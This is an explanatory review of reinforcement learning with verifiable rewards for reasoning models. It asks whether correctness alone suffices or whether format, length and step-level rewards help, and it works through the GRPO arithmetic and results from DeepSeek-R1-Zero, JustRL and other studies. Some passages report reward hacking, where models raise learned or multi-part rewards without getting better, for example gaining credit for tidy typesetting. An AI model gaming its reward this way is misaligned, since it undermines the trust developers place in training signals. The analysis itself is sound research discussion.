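# Is a Correctness Reward Enough to Train Reasoning Models, or Are Added Rewards Needed?

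## What is rewarded when a model is trained to reason

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers. Developers get this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from a check with a definite result, such as whether the final number matches an answer key or the code passes its tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such checks, trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

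The simplest correctness reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A reward based only on that judgement is called an outcome-only reward. Many developers add auxiliary terms, such as a bonus for following the requested format, a penalty for long responses, or a score for good intermediate steps. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek combined an outcome reward with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Other groups have trained models that reason well with an outcome-only reward. The dispute is over what the added terms contribute, which depends on how a reward affects a model.

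### One training step

In training with a correctness reward, the model writes a group of responses to a maths question that has a reference answer, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differ. A verifier, the program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference. The result determines each response's reward, which the training method uses to change the model. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

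An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how well a response will do, and credits the response for beating the prediction. GRPO saves the cost of that network by using the group itself as the yardstick. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

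Suppose the group has eight responses and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make the two correct responses more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those numbers. GRPO discourages large changes in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a response's probability far from its value when the model wrote it, and a separate penalty (the KL term) grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The model then writes responses to new questions, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

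With an outcome-only reward, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. If a response has nine sound steps and one mistake that makes its answer wrong, all ten steps get −0.58, while bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck gets +1.73. Training can distinguish useful steps from useless ones only over many samples, because useful steps appear more often in responses that reach the right answer.

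The size of the advantage also depends on how hard the question is for the current model:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare correct response a large advantage. It also biases training towards questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Some later recipes omit the division. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, so the two correct responses in the example would get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25.

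The rows with zeros matter most for deciding whether added rewards are needed. When all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, they receive the same reward, so the question contributes nothing to the update. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, but in practice a small constant in the denominator makes the result zero.) Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If the model's solve rate on a question, its chance of answering correctly in one attempt, is 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct response. The computing spent on the other 92% provides no training signal about correctness.

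### What a reward can score

A correctness reward is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For maths questions, DeepSeek's verifier compares the answer with a reference; for programming questions, it runs the code against test cases. This check is easy to run wherever a verifier exists. Its weakness, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the signal is sparse and doesn't show which step caused the success or failure.

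A format reward scores a response's layout. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a response gets 1 if it follows the prescribed template and 0 if it does not. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives 0 for a valid layout and −1 for an invalid one. Under GRPO, the two versions are equivalent if developers add them to the same correctness reward with the same weight, because they differ only by a constant, which is removed when GRPO subtracts the group mean. A term's size relative to the correctness reward therefore matters more than whether developers call it a bonus or a penalty.

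Length penalties usually begin some way before a hard limit. In the same *Knowledge-Level Consistency* recipe, the penalty is zero up to a threshold, then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum length and stays there. If the maximum were 10,000 tokens and the penalty began 2,000 tokens earlier, a response of 8,000 tokens would lose nothing, one of 9,000 would lose half a point, and one of 10,000 would lose a full point. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a variant that weakens the penalty on difficult problems so that the model can reason for longer when necessary. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a length term that encourages short reasoning when the answer is correct and longer reasoning when it is wrong.

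Step-level rewards score the reasoning itself, usually with a process reward model, a network trained to judge whether each step is good. *Let's Verify Step by Step* introduced PRM800K, a well-known dataset for training such models. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses step-level rewards. The process reward model scores every step of every response, the method normalises all those scores together, and each token receives the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. For example, if a three-step solution has normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1.5, tokens in the first step receive 0, those in the second receive −1, and those in the third receive −1.5. This feedback is much more detailed than a single score for the whole response, but it is less trustworthy. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a process reward model as a learned approximation that can be biased or badly calibrated,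 whereas a good verifier checks against the truth.

Developers typically add these terms to the correctness reward before the group comparison, so a model can learn layout from a group of responses that are all wrong. If eight responses are wrong but four have the right layout, a correctness reward alone yields no update. With a format point of equal weight added, the formula returns +1 for the four with the right layout and −1 for the others, the same values it would return if half the group had solved the problem.

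### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), made this style of training famous. Developers normally begin by fine-tuning a model on worked examples. DeepSeek's team skipped that step, which is why the name includes "Zero", and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would discover.

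The researchers used a template that had the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO used the results to update it. Training ran for 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. During training, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Taking the most common answer over many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked and revised its own work, though nobody had shown it how to do so.

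People often cite DeepSeek-R1 as the standard example of outcome-only training, and the paper's introduction describes the reward as "solely based on the correctness of final predictions against ground-truth answers". But the section on reward design, two pages later, combines an accuracy reward with an equally weighted format reward, which encouraged the model to enclose its reasoning in designated tags. Both descriptions have carried over into the literature. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, cites DeepSeek-R1 both as its example of a reward that depends only on the final answer and as an example of a format reward.

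On a charitable reading, the two statements are compatible because the format term may have mattered only early in training. It rewarded the tags around the reasoning, not the content, and once every response in a group had the tags, the format points were equal and cancelled out of the advantage. But this is an inference from the formula, and the introduction's literal claim is wrong because R1-Zero had an auxiliary term with the same weight as correctness.

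The researchers chose not to use any neural reward model, whether for final answers or for steps, mainly because of reward hacking, in which the model under training finds responses that score well without being good. They had observed that learned scorers are susceptible to this in large-scale runs. Retraining the scorer would also have taken more computing power and complicated the pipeline. The case they document in most detail comes from a different setting, the helpfulness scorer they used in later work on DeepSeek-R1, where the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This evidence comes more from experience than from a controlled comparison. It counts against added rewards that rely on learned scorers, such as process reward models, but not against format checks or length penalties, which take only a few lines of code.

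### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

Much of the disagreement over added rewards comes from people answering different questions with the same word.

Calling a reward term unnecessary can mean only that the model still improves without it. This is the weakest version of the claim and the easiest to establish, because one successful run without the term proves it for that base model and set of questions. Such a run doesn't show whether a weaker model, which almost never produces a correct answer to reinforce, would begin to improve.

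Saying that a term is unnecessary for the best accuracy is a much stronger claim, because it means the model ends up as accurate without the term as with it. Testing this requires an ablation, in which researchers train the same model on the same data for the same time, once with the term and once without it. The rise to 77.9% doesn't show whether the format term was necessary, because the reward in that run included it.

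An added reward can also be unnecessary for qualities other than accuracy, such as readable reasoning, short responses, or reasoning that a person could check. A correctness reward gives the same score to a clear solution and a muddled one if their final answers match, so these qualities have to come from the base model or arise as a side effect of training. R1-Zero did poorly on such qualities. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, while its base model scored 58.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a language consistency reward, among other changes, and accepted the slight loss of performance it caused.

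Researchers hold four views on whether a correctness reward is enough, and they do not all mean the same thing by "enough." The first is that checking the final answer is enough to produce strong reasoning, and that any added reward is at best redundant and at worst another thing for the model to exploit. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) interprets its preliminary experiments this way. The second is that added rewards make learning possible, or at least practical, because a model that rarely succeeds needs some signal before it produces its first correct answers. The third is that added rewards are needed for qualities a correctness check cannot measure, even if correctness is enough for accuracy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument. The fourth is that the starting model matters more than the reward. The survey *Sailing by the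 Stars* (2025) reports that, for some models, even random or incorrect rewards can substitute for correct ones.

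## The case for rewarding correctness alone

Researchers who train with an outcome-only reward argue that a model learns as much about layout, length and sound steps as it needs while learning to get answers right, and that rewarding these separately tends to hinder that learning. They don't usually argue that these qualities are unimportant.

A correctness reward already pushes the model towards a usable format and a workable length, because the verifier gives nothing to a response whose answer it can't find or that reaches the length limit before answering. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, add that strict format rules discourage exploration, because a model that has just found a correct line of reasoning loses credit if it writes the answer in the wrong place. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* makes the strongest claim, calling a simple rule "not only sufficient but optimal" on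 the grounds that minimal design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking".

The case for rewarding correctness alone draws on a broader argument about scale. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* applies this argument to reasoning models, claiming that the large gains come from more data, bigger models and longer training, and that clever design matters much less. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It points out that developers often add a technique to stabilize a training run that already uses several others, so nobody can tell whether the new technique solves a real problem or one caused by an earlier addition. It recommends starting simple, scaling up, and adding a technique only when the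 simple version has demonstrably failed.

### Matching DeepSeek without a format reward

The Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University built Open-Reasoner-Zero as an open counterpart to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose predictor network is called the critic. They collected about 129,000 maths and reasoning problems, leaving out proofs and multiple-choice questions because a simple rule can't score them reliably. They also left out problems that a test model solved too often or never.

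At each training step, the model generated 64 responses to each of 128 questions. The reward was 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The team used no KL term and set PPO's two discounting parameters to 1. With both parameters at 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. For example, if the critic predicts a 0.3 chance of success halfway through a response, the tokens there get +0.7 before normalisation if the response is correct and −0.3 if it is wrong.

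Nobody paid the model for using the tags, yet it took to them early in training. The prompt described the layout and even supplied the opening tag of the reasoning, and with that help the untrained base model already produced well-formed responses with high probability. The reward did the rest. A correct answer outside the tags earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so training reinforces only the correct responses that also have the right layout. (The extraction rule is in effect a format requirement of its own.)

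DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, so the results can be compared directly. StepFun's page for *Open-Reasoner-Zero* adds DAPO-Qwen-32B to the comparison, a model trained with a recipe that includes a length penalty.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | not given | 91.6 | 55.0 |
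| DAPO-Qwen-32B, as StepFun measured it | 48.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 16 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The DAPO model's 16% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its scores on both sets probably reflect a mismatch between its answer format and StepFun's scoring. It is slightly ahead on the two AIME sets, where the scoring seems to have worked.

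Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead over DeepSeek's model is small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 1.1 points is a third of a question. The safe reading is that the two models are equally good, which is still a notable result for a run with no format reward. The paper also stresses that its run needed only a tenth as many training steps, but steps are a poor unit of comparison because each one used 8,192 responses, sixteen times as many as a step of R1-Zero. If DeepSeek trained its 32B model with batches of R1-Zero's size, Open-Reasoner-Zero generated more responses in total than DeepSeek did.

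The recipe worked on more than one model and more than one subject. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 32B model rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, above the 69.2% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. StepFun also applied the recipe to a 14B model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 69.7% to 75.2%.

The project's evidence doesn't support the word "optimal". The two 32B runs differ in their algorithm, data and KL term as well as their reward, so the table doesn't show whether a format reward would have helped or hurt. The paper includes ablations of PPO's settings, the KL term, the amount of data and the sampling method. For the reward, it cites only "preliminary experiments" in which complicated functions proved unnecessary and could leave room for exploitation. This deserves some weight because it comes from people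 who had tried the alternative, but it isn't a controlled result.

### Ten base models and a format penalty

Success with Qwen2.5 may not generalize to other models, because its base models already follow instructions and check their own work before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained ten base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models, using GRPO, a correctness reward of 1 or 0, and the same hyperparameters for all. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, with the difficulty matched to the model's ability. The weaker models also got a simpler prompt.

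| Base model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
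| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

Every model's average score across six maths benchmarks improved, and the gains were about as large outside the Qwen family as within it. For Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses that verified or backtracked rose from almost none to roughly half, although neither behaviour was rewarded. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations.

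Mistral-7B's average score more than tripled, mostly because its GSM8K score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. But many of its responses ran until they hit the length limit, and the researchers found that these contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages. The correctness reward improved the model's score but did not teach it to reason nearly as well as the larger Mistral.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the training only made the base model's most likely answers more likely. If so, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. They gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts per problem, both before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead.

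The study's most direct evidence on added rewards comes from an ablation. It compared a reward based only on correctness with one that gave −1 to any response that failed to put its final answer in a box, even if the answer was right. Under the second rule, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, with its responses lengthening rapidly early in training and its accuracy failing to improve. Qwen2.5-7B, which could use the box from the start, did well at first but then declined, and its reasoning grew much shorter.

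Suppose a weak model gives eight responses, of which two are correct but unboxed, four are boxed but wrong, and two are unboxed and wrong. Under the correctness reward, the two correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58, provided the verifier can still find the unboxed answers. Under the strict rule, the four boxed responses score 0 and the other four score −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the boxed wrong responses get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1, and the update makes the correct ones less likely.

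This explains Llama's result better than Qwen's. Like R1-Zero's format points, the penalty cancels out once every response in a group complies, so it should not affect a model that uses the box from the start. Zeng and colleagues do not separately explain why Qwen2.5-7B declined.

The penalty is also unusually harsh because it ranks a correct answer in the wrong place below a wrong answer in the right place. A bonus of 0.2 for using the box would avoid this, since an unboxed correct response would score 1 and a boxed wrong one 0.2. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which describes another method for training models on maths, reports that simple additive format rewards often gave the best performance, while a complicated rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer caused early collapse. The SimpleRL-Zoo ablation is good evidence against rigid format penalties for models that can't yet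 follow the format, but it provides little evidence about mild bonuses.

### A fixed recipe against nine stages

JustRL extends the argument to a different kind of model, the small distilled model. By late 2025, developers generally made small reasoning models by distillation, which means fine-tuning on a larger model's outputs, and then improved them with increasingly elaborate reinforcement learning. ProRL-V2, the strongest released competitor in the first of JustRL's two comparisons, had gone through nine training stages with scheduled length penalties.

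He and colleagues used one fixed set of hyperparameters throughout training. They used GRPO with eight responses per question, a reward based only on correctness, a rule-based verifier, and a limit of 16,000 tokens for the question and response combined. Their only stabilising technique was a looser upper bound on how far a single update can raise a token's probability. They trained two distilled models of 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, each for about 15 days on 32 GPUs.

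Across nine maths benchmarks, the first model's score rose from 37.65% to 54.87%, compared with 53.08% for ProRL-V2. The second model's score rose from 56.74% to 64.32%, compared with 63.81% for QuestA, which gives the model partial solutions as hints. The first run trained smoothly for over 4,000 steps. Responses began at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens and settled at 4,000 to 5,000 by step 1,000, though the reward did not directly penalise length.

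The blog version of the study, ICLR Blogposts' *JustRL*, reports that He and colleagues continued the first run for another 480 steps, and the average moved between 54.27% and 54.87%. Fluctuation of that size can't account for the 1.8-point lead over ProRL-V2, but it could account for the half-point lead over QuestA. The extra steps brought no further overall improvement. The team says this starting model might have reached its ceiling without other techniques, or might only need more training.

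The claim that JustRL used half the compute of ProRL-V2 is weaker than it looks, because it depends on a guess about ProRL-V2's training run. Counting every response at its maximum permitted length, He and colleagues estimate about 140 billion tokens for JustRL and 280 billion for ProRL-V2. They double ProRL-V2's figure because its recipe discards groups whose responses all score the same, and they assume that this removes half the groups. Without the doubling, the same arithmetic gives about 138 billion tokens for ProRL-V2 and 144 billion for JustRL. The paper acknowledges that JustRL's compute would then be only "comparable". Equal compute with a much simpler recipe would still be a good result.

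He and colleagues then tried to improve the recipe in two further runs, but neither succeeded. The first added a length penalty over the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. The second kept the penalty and also replaced the verifier with a more lenient one, which recognises correct answers in unexpected forms. Each run lasted more than 3,000 steps.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 plateau | Entropy late in training |
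|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, strict verifier | 55% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| With length penalty | 50% | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| With length penalty and lenient verifier | 45% | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it falls early, the model's responses to a question become alike, and comparing them within each group provides less signal for training. He and colleagues infer that the penalty pushed the model into short responses before it had explored what worked. The blog version reports that all three runs ended at similar lengths, between 3,500 and 4,500 tokens, so the penalty got the model to that range sooner but did not make its responses shorter in the long run.

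These experiments are the closest thing the correctness-only view has to a controlled test of a common auxiliary term, but He and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also give three AIME 2024 figures for the basic recipe: 52.6% in the results table, 55% in the ablation and 58% in the opening chart. The gap between the highest and lowest is as large as the effect of the length penalty. A real effect is still likely, because the curves diverge steadily after step 2,000 and entropy halves. They never tested the lenient verifier without the penalty, and the verifier isn't an auxiliary term, since it changes what counts as correct. One of their explanations for the lenient verifier's failure is that the strict verifier made the model more precise by requiring exact formatting. If that is right, the basic recipe already benefited from a formatting requirement.

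### What the JustRL comparison can support

He and colleagues write that they "don't advocate simplicity as dogma," and they acknowledge limits to their result. They tested only mathematics, at one model size. They say that they "can't isolate" which techniques cause instability and which cure it, and that the length penalty works in DAPO, the recipe it came from. They also say that additions may help when rewards are noisier, when compute is very limited, or when trying to exceed the current performance ceiling.

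The starting models also limit the inference. A distilled model already lays out its answers, checks its work and reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to do this from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had used rewards for format and language consistency. JustRL shows that a model can do without auxiliary rewards after such training, but not that it can do without them at every stage. The model's early scores reflect this preparation. The average reward began at about −0.6, which means one response in five was correct if the scores were +1 and −1. If all questions were equally hard, 83% of groups of eight responses would contain a correct one from the first step.

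*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines what the gains consist of by comparing twenty released models with their starting models, which already wrote out long reasoning. It samples eight responses per problem under fixed token limits and divides each gain into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means reaching an answer before the limit. Reliability means being right once finished. Reach is the number of problems solved on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the number on which the reverse happened.

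JustRL's first model is one of four whose starting model often failed to finish within the training limit. On physics problems at that limit, greater reliability accounted for only about a third of its gain, or half when Yang counted only problems that both models finished. Most of the rest came from finishing more often. A correctness reward does teach models to keep their answers to a workable length, as its supporters say, but some of the improvement that looks like better reasoning comes from finishing in time. JustRL's own tests allowed 32,000 tokens, twice the training limit, so finishing should explain less of the headline scores.

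None of this is evidence for elaborate recipes. ProRL-V2, which trained under a limit of 8,000 tokens, improved on physics only by finishing more of its answers. This makes its comparison with JustRL harder to interpret, because the two models trained under different limits and learned to write at different lengths. ProRL-V2's training data also included science problems, while JustRL's was all mathematics.

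Yang found that reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of his four test sets, which seems to contradict the lasting lead that Zeng and colleagues found for Mistral-Small-24B over 128 attempts. But Zeng and colleagues started with base models, while Yang started with models whose abilities distillation had already widened, so there may have been less left in Yang's models for a correctness reward to uncover.

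### Runs from 2026

Later work has repeated the basic result. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen3-4B, with no prior distillation, on the same maths problems as JustRL. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 7.1% at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, and levelled off between 50% and 54% after about 150 steps.

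Results outside mathematics are less uniform. *Physics-R1* (2026), a project on olympiad physics problems with diagrams, recommends a binary correctness reward over a five-part reward that the team also built. Unlike the binary reward, which ranks all wrong responses to a question equally, the five-part reward ranked some above others, partly for tidy mathematical typesetting, so the model could gain credit without improving its physics. At the same training step, the model trained with the binary reward did better, by the widest margin on one of the project's own olympiad tests.

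For models that search for information, a rule to reward correctness alone leaves much undecided, because there are several reasonable ways to score an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) cites JustRL as its reason for keeping plain GRPO and varying only the reward. It compares a reward for an exact match with one that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Partial credit did better in two of the three studies it considers, with models of 0.8 and 7 billion parameters. In the third, the model stopped giving final answers, and partial credit did better only after the researchers added a penalty on the model's actions. What triggers that collapse is still unknown.

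Some apparent failures of outcome-only training come from faults in the setup rather than the reward. In *CoTrace* (2026), a study of models that work by typing commands into a computer terminal, every early attempt scored zero because the prompt lacked its task template and the working directory pointed to the wrong place. Every advantage was therefore zero, and the task looked beyond the model's ability. Allowing longer responses cut truncation from 88% to zero but still produced no submissions. The model began to earn rewards once the team fixed both faults. This supports the advice to get a simple baseline working first, since a bonus for partial progress might have hidden the faults.

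In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the argument from scale, training base models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 and the larger 89.1%. The smaller model had needed a hand-designed reward to make it structure its work and check itself, while the larger did both without one. Tang and colleagues present this as a case of the bitter lesson. If that holds up, some added rewards become unnecessary as models get larger.

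But their trillion-parameter run also used a format reward, weighted equally with correctness, throughout training, even though they describe its strategies as emerging without auxiliary rewards. When they tested a loose version of the format reward on the 104-billion-parameter model, the model wrote garbled text after the answer and its reward stopped improving. A stricter version, which required the response to end straight after the closing answer tag, fixed this. They report no run without any format reward, so the test doesn't show whether one was necessary. A correctness check that accepted only properly ended responses might have had the same effect.

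Response length was also a problem in Ring-Zero, where responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model already answered perfectly. In JustRL, responses shrank on their own. Doubling Ring-Zero's token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response but raised the reward only slightly. Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to summing the update over tokens, which gives long responses more influence. Averaging within each response instead kept lengths flat. To shorten what the model had already learned to write, they retrained the base model on the shortest correct responses. This avoided adding a length penalty to the reward but made the training pipeline longer.

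*JustRL II* (MiniCPM RL Team, 2026) is the most direct challenge to JustRL. The team applied JustRL's standard GRPO recipe to a 2-billion-parameter model with a limit of 128,000 tokens, adding a filter that discarded groups of responses with identical rewards. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 61% to 74% in about 150 steps but did not improve over the next 250. Responses grew from around 30,000 tokens to nearly 50,000, truncation rose from 1% to between 6% and 8%, and repetitive text became more common. The smooth training that He and colleagues saw with a 16,000-token limit did not carry over to the longer limit.

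A fuller recipe took the same model to 81%. It restored a critic, so that different tokens in a response could receive different credit, and replaced the original set of about 100,000 problems with a cleaned set of 32,412. OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, the page for the starting model, also lists a control on overlong responses. According to that page, the simple recipe stalled at 74% on the cleaned set too, which would mean that the cleaning alone does not explain the gain.

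The critic is the more interesting candidate for defenders of correctness-only rewards. StepFun had chosen PPO for Open-Reasoner-Zero because, it argued, a critic can give less credit to a repetitive passage in a response that ends in the right answer, and GRPO can't. By that argument, long reasoning requires better credit assignment within a response, and the reward can stay the same. But the fuller recipe added the critic and the length control together, so its final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

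## The case for added rewards as an aid to learning

Most of the correctness-only runs described so far started from models that could already solve a useful share of their training questions. The case for added rewards is strongest for models that can't, because a correctness reward gives GRPO no signal when every response in a group is wrong.

How often this happens depends on the solve rate. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. In a group of G independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is

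$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-p)^G$$

| Solve rate | No success in a group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

At a solve rate of 1%, a group needs 69 responses before a success becomes more likely than not. At 0.1%, it needs 693.

A model with a low average solve rate can still solve some questions often enough to learn from them. A model that averages 1% might solve 5% of the questions a fifth of the time and never solve the rest. Only about 5% of its groups of 16 would then contain a success, compared with 15% if all questions were equally hard. But the groups for the easier questions would average about three successes, and training could start there. Whether the model ever learns to solve the other questions depends on how well that progress carries over.

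An added reward can break the tie in a group of responses that are all incorrect, but this helps only if the responses it favours are closer to a correct solution than the rest.

### What credit for steps could save

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. The solve rate is 1 in 1,024, so 98% of groups of 16 responses contain no success, and the model needs about a thousand responses to produce one. With 20 steps, it needs about a million. But almost every group contains some responses that get the first step right and some that don't, so a reward for each correct step can teach the model the first step, then the second, and so on. The number of responses it needs then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of doubling with each one.

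Step-level rewards don't necessarily need far fewer samples than outcome rewards. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-level rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. Their theorem assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations a good solution passes through. The ten-step problem violates that assumption at the start of training, because a few hundred responses will probably include no complete path to the answer. The theorem therefore supports outcome-only training once the model sometimes succeeds, but it doesn't explain how the model gets its first successes. A polynomial factor can also require many more samples in practice when solutions are long.

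### Partial credit in practice

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, tested a reward for near misses. They trained models to rewrite primary-school maths problems in abstract symbols, so that an equation solver could work out the answer. One reward checked whether the solver reached the right number. The other compared the model's symbolic derivation with a reference, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other:

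$$r_{\text{symbolic}} = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{length of the longer derivation}}\right)$$

A derivation that needs three edits, where the longer of the two has ten symbols, earns 70% of the maximum even if its answer is wrong. The ablation gave these accuracies on GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in familiar problems:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
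|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 29.6 | 78.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning, correctness only | 37.6 | 83.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning, with partial credit | 44.6 | 90.2 |

A correctness reward alone improved both models, and adding partial credit raised each by another seven points. This is strong evidence that partial credit helped, but probably not mainly by providing a learning signal when every attempt in a group failed. If that were the main reason, the small model should have gained much more than the large one, which already solved most problems. A likelier explanation is that the reference derivation contains more information than an answer key. However, few training sets include such references, and the partial-credit reward also penalises valid derivations that differ from the reference.

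Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, replaced the reference with a judge, the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b. They studied abductive reasoning, inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does from symptoms. Their reward is the average of three scores. The first is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second is the share of details in the evidence that the reasoning accounts for. The third is 1 if the reasoning moves from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it does both. The judge gave the second and third scores.

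They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 examples, then tested them on 11 other tasks, including medical diagnosis and debugging. The full reward beat correctness alone for every model on every task, by 2.7 points on average. For two of the models, they also tried adding one process score at a time. The table shows each model's average gain over its starting score, in percentage points:

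| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| Correctness and evidence coverage | +6.37 | +4.29 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.26 | +3.93 |
| All three | +8.15 | +7.31 |

Each process score adds about half a point or less on its own, while the two together add 2.2 and 3.5 points. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the scores complement each other. They may be right, but the combined gain is surprisingly large compared with the separate gains, and the results have no error bars. Some of the single-task gains are tiny, such as a rise from 71.75% to 72.25% for Qwen3-4B on a test of choosing the more likely explanation. The consistency of the results across 44 comparisons is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

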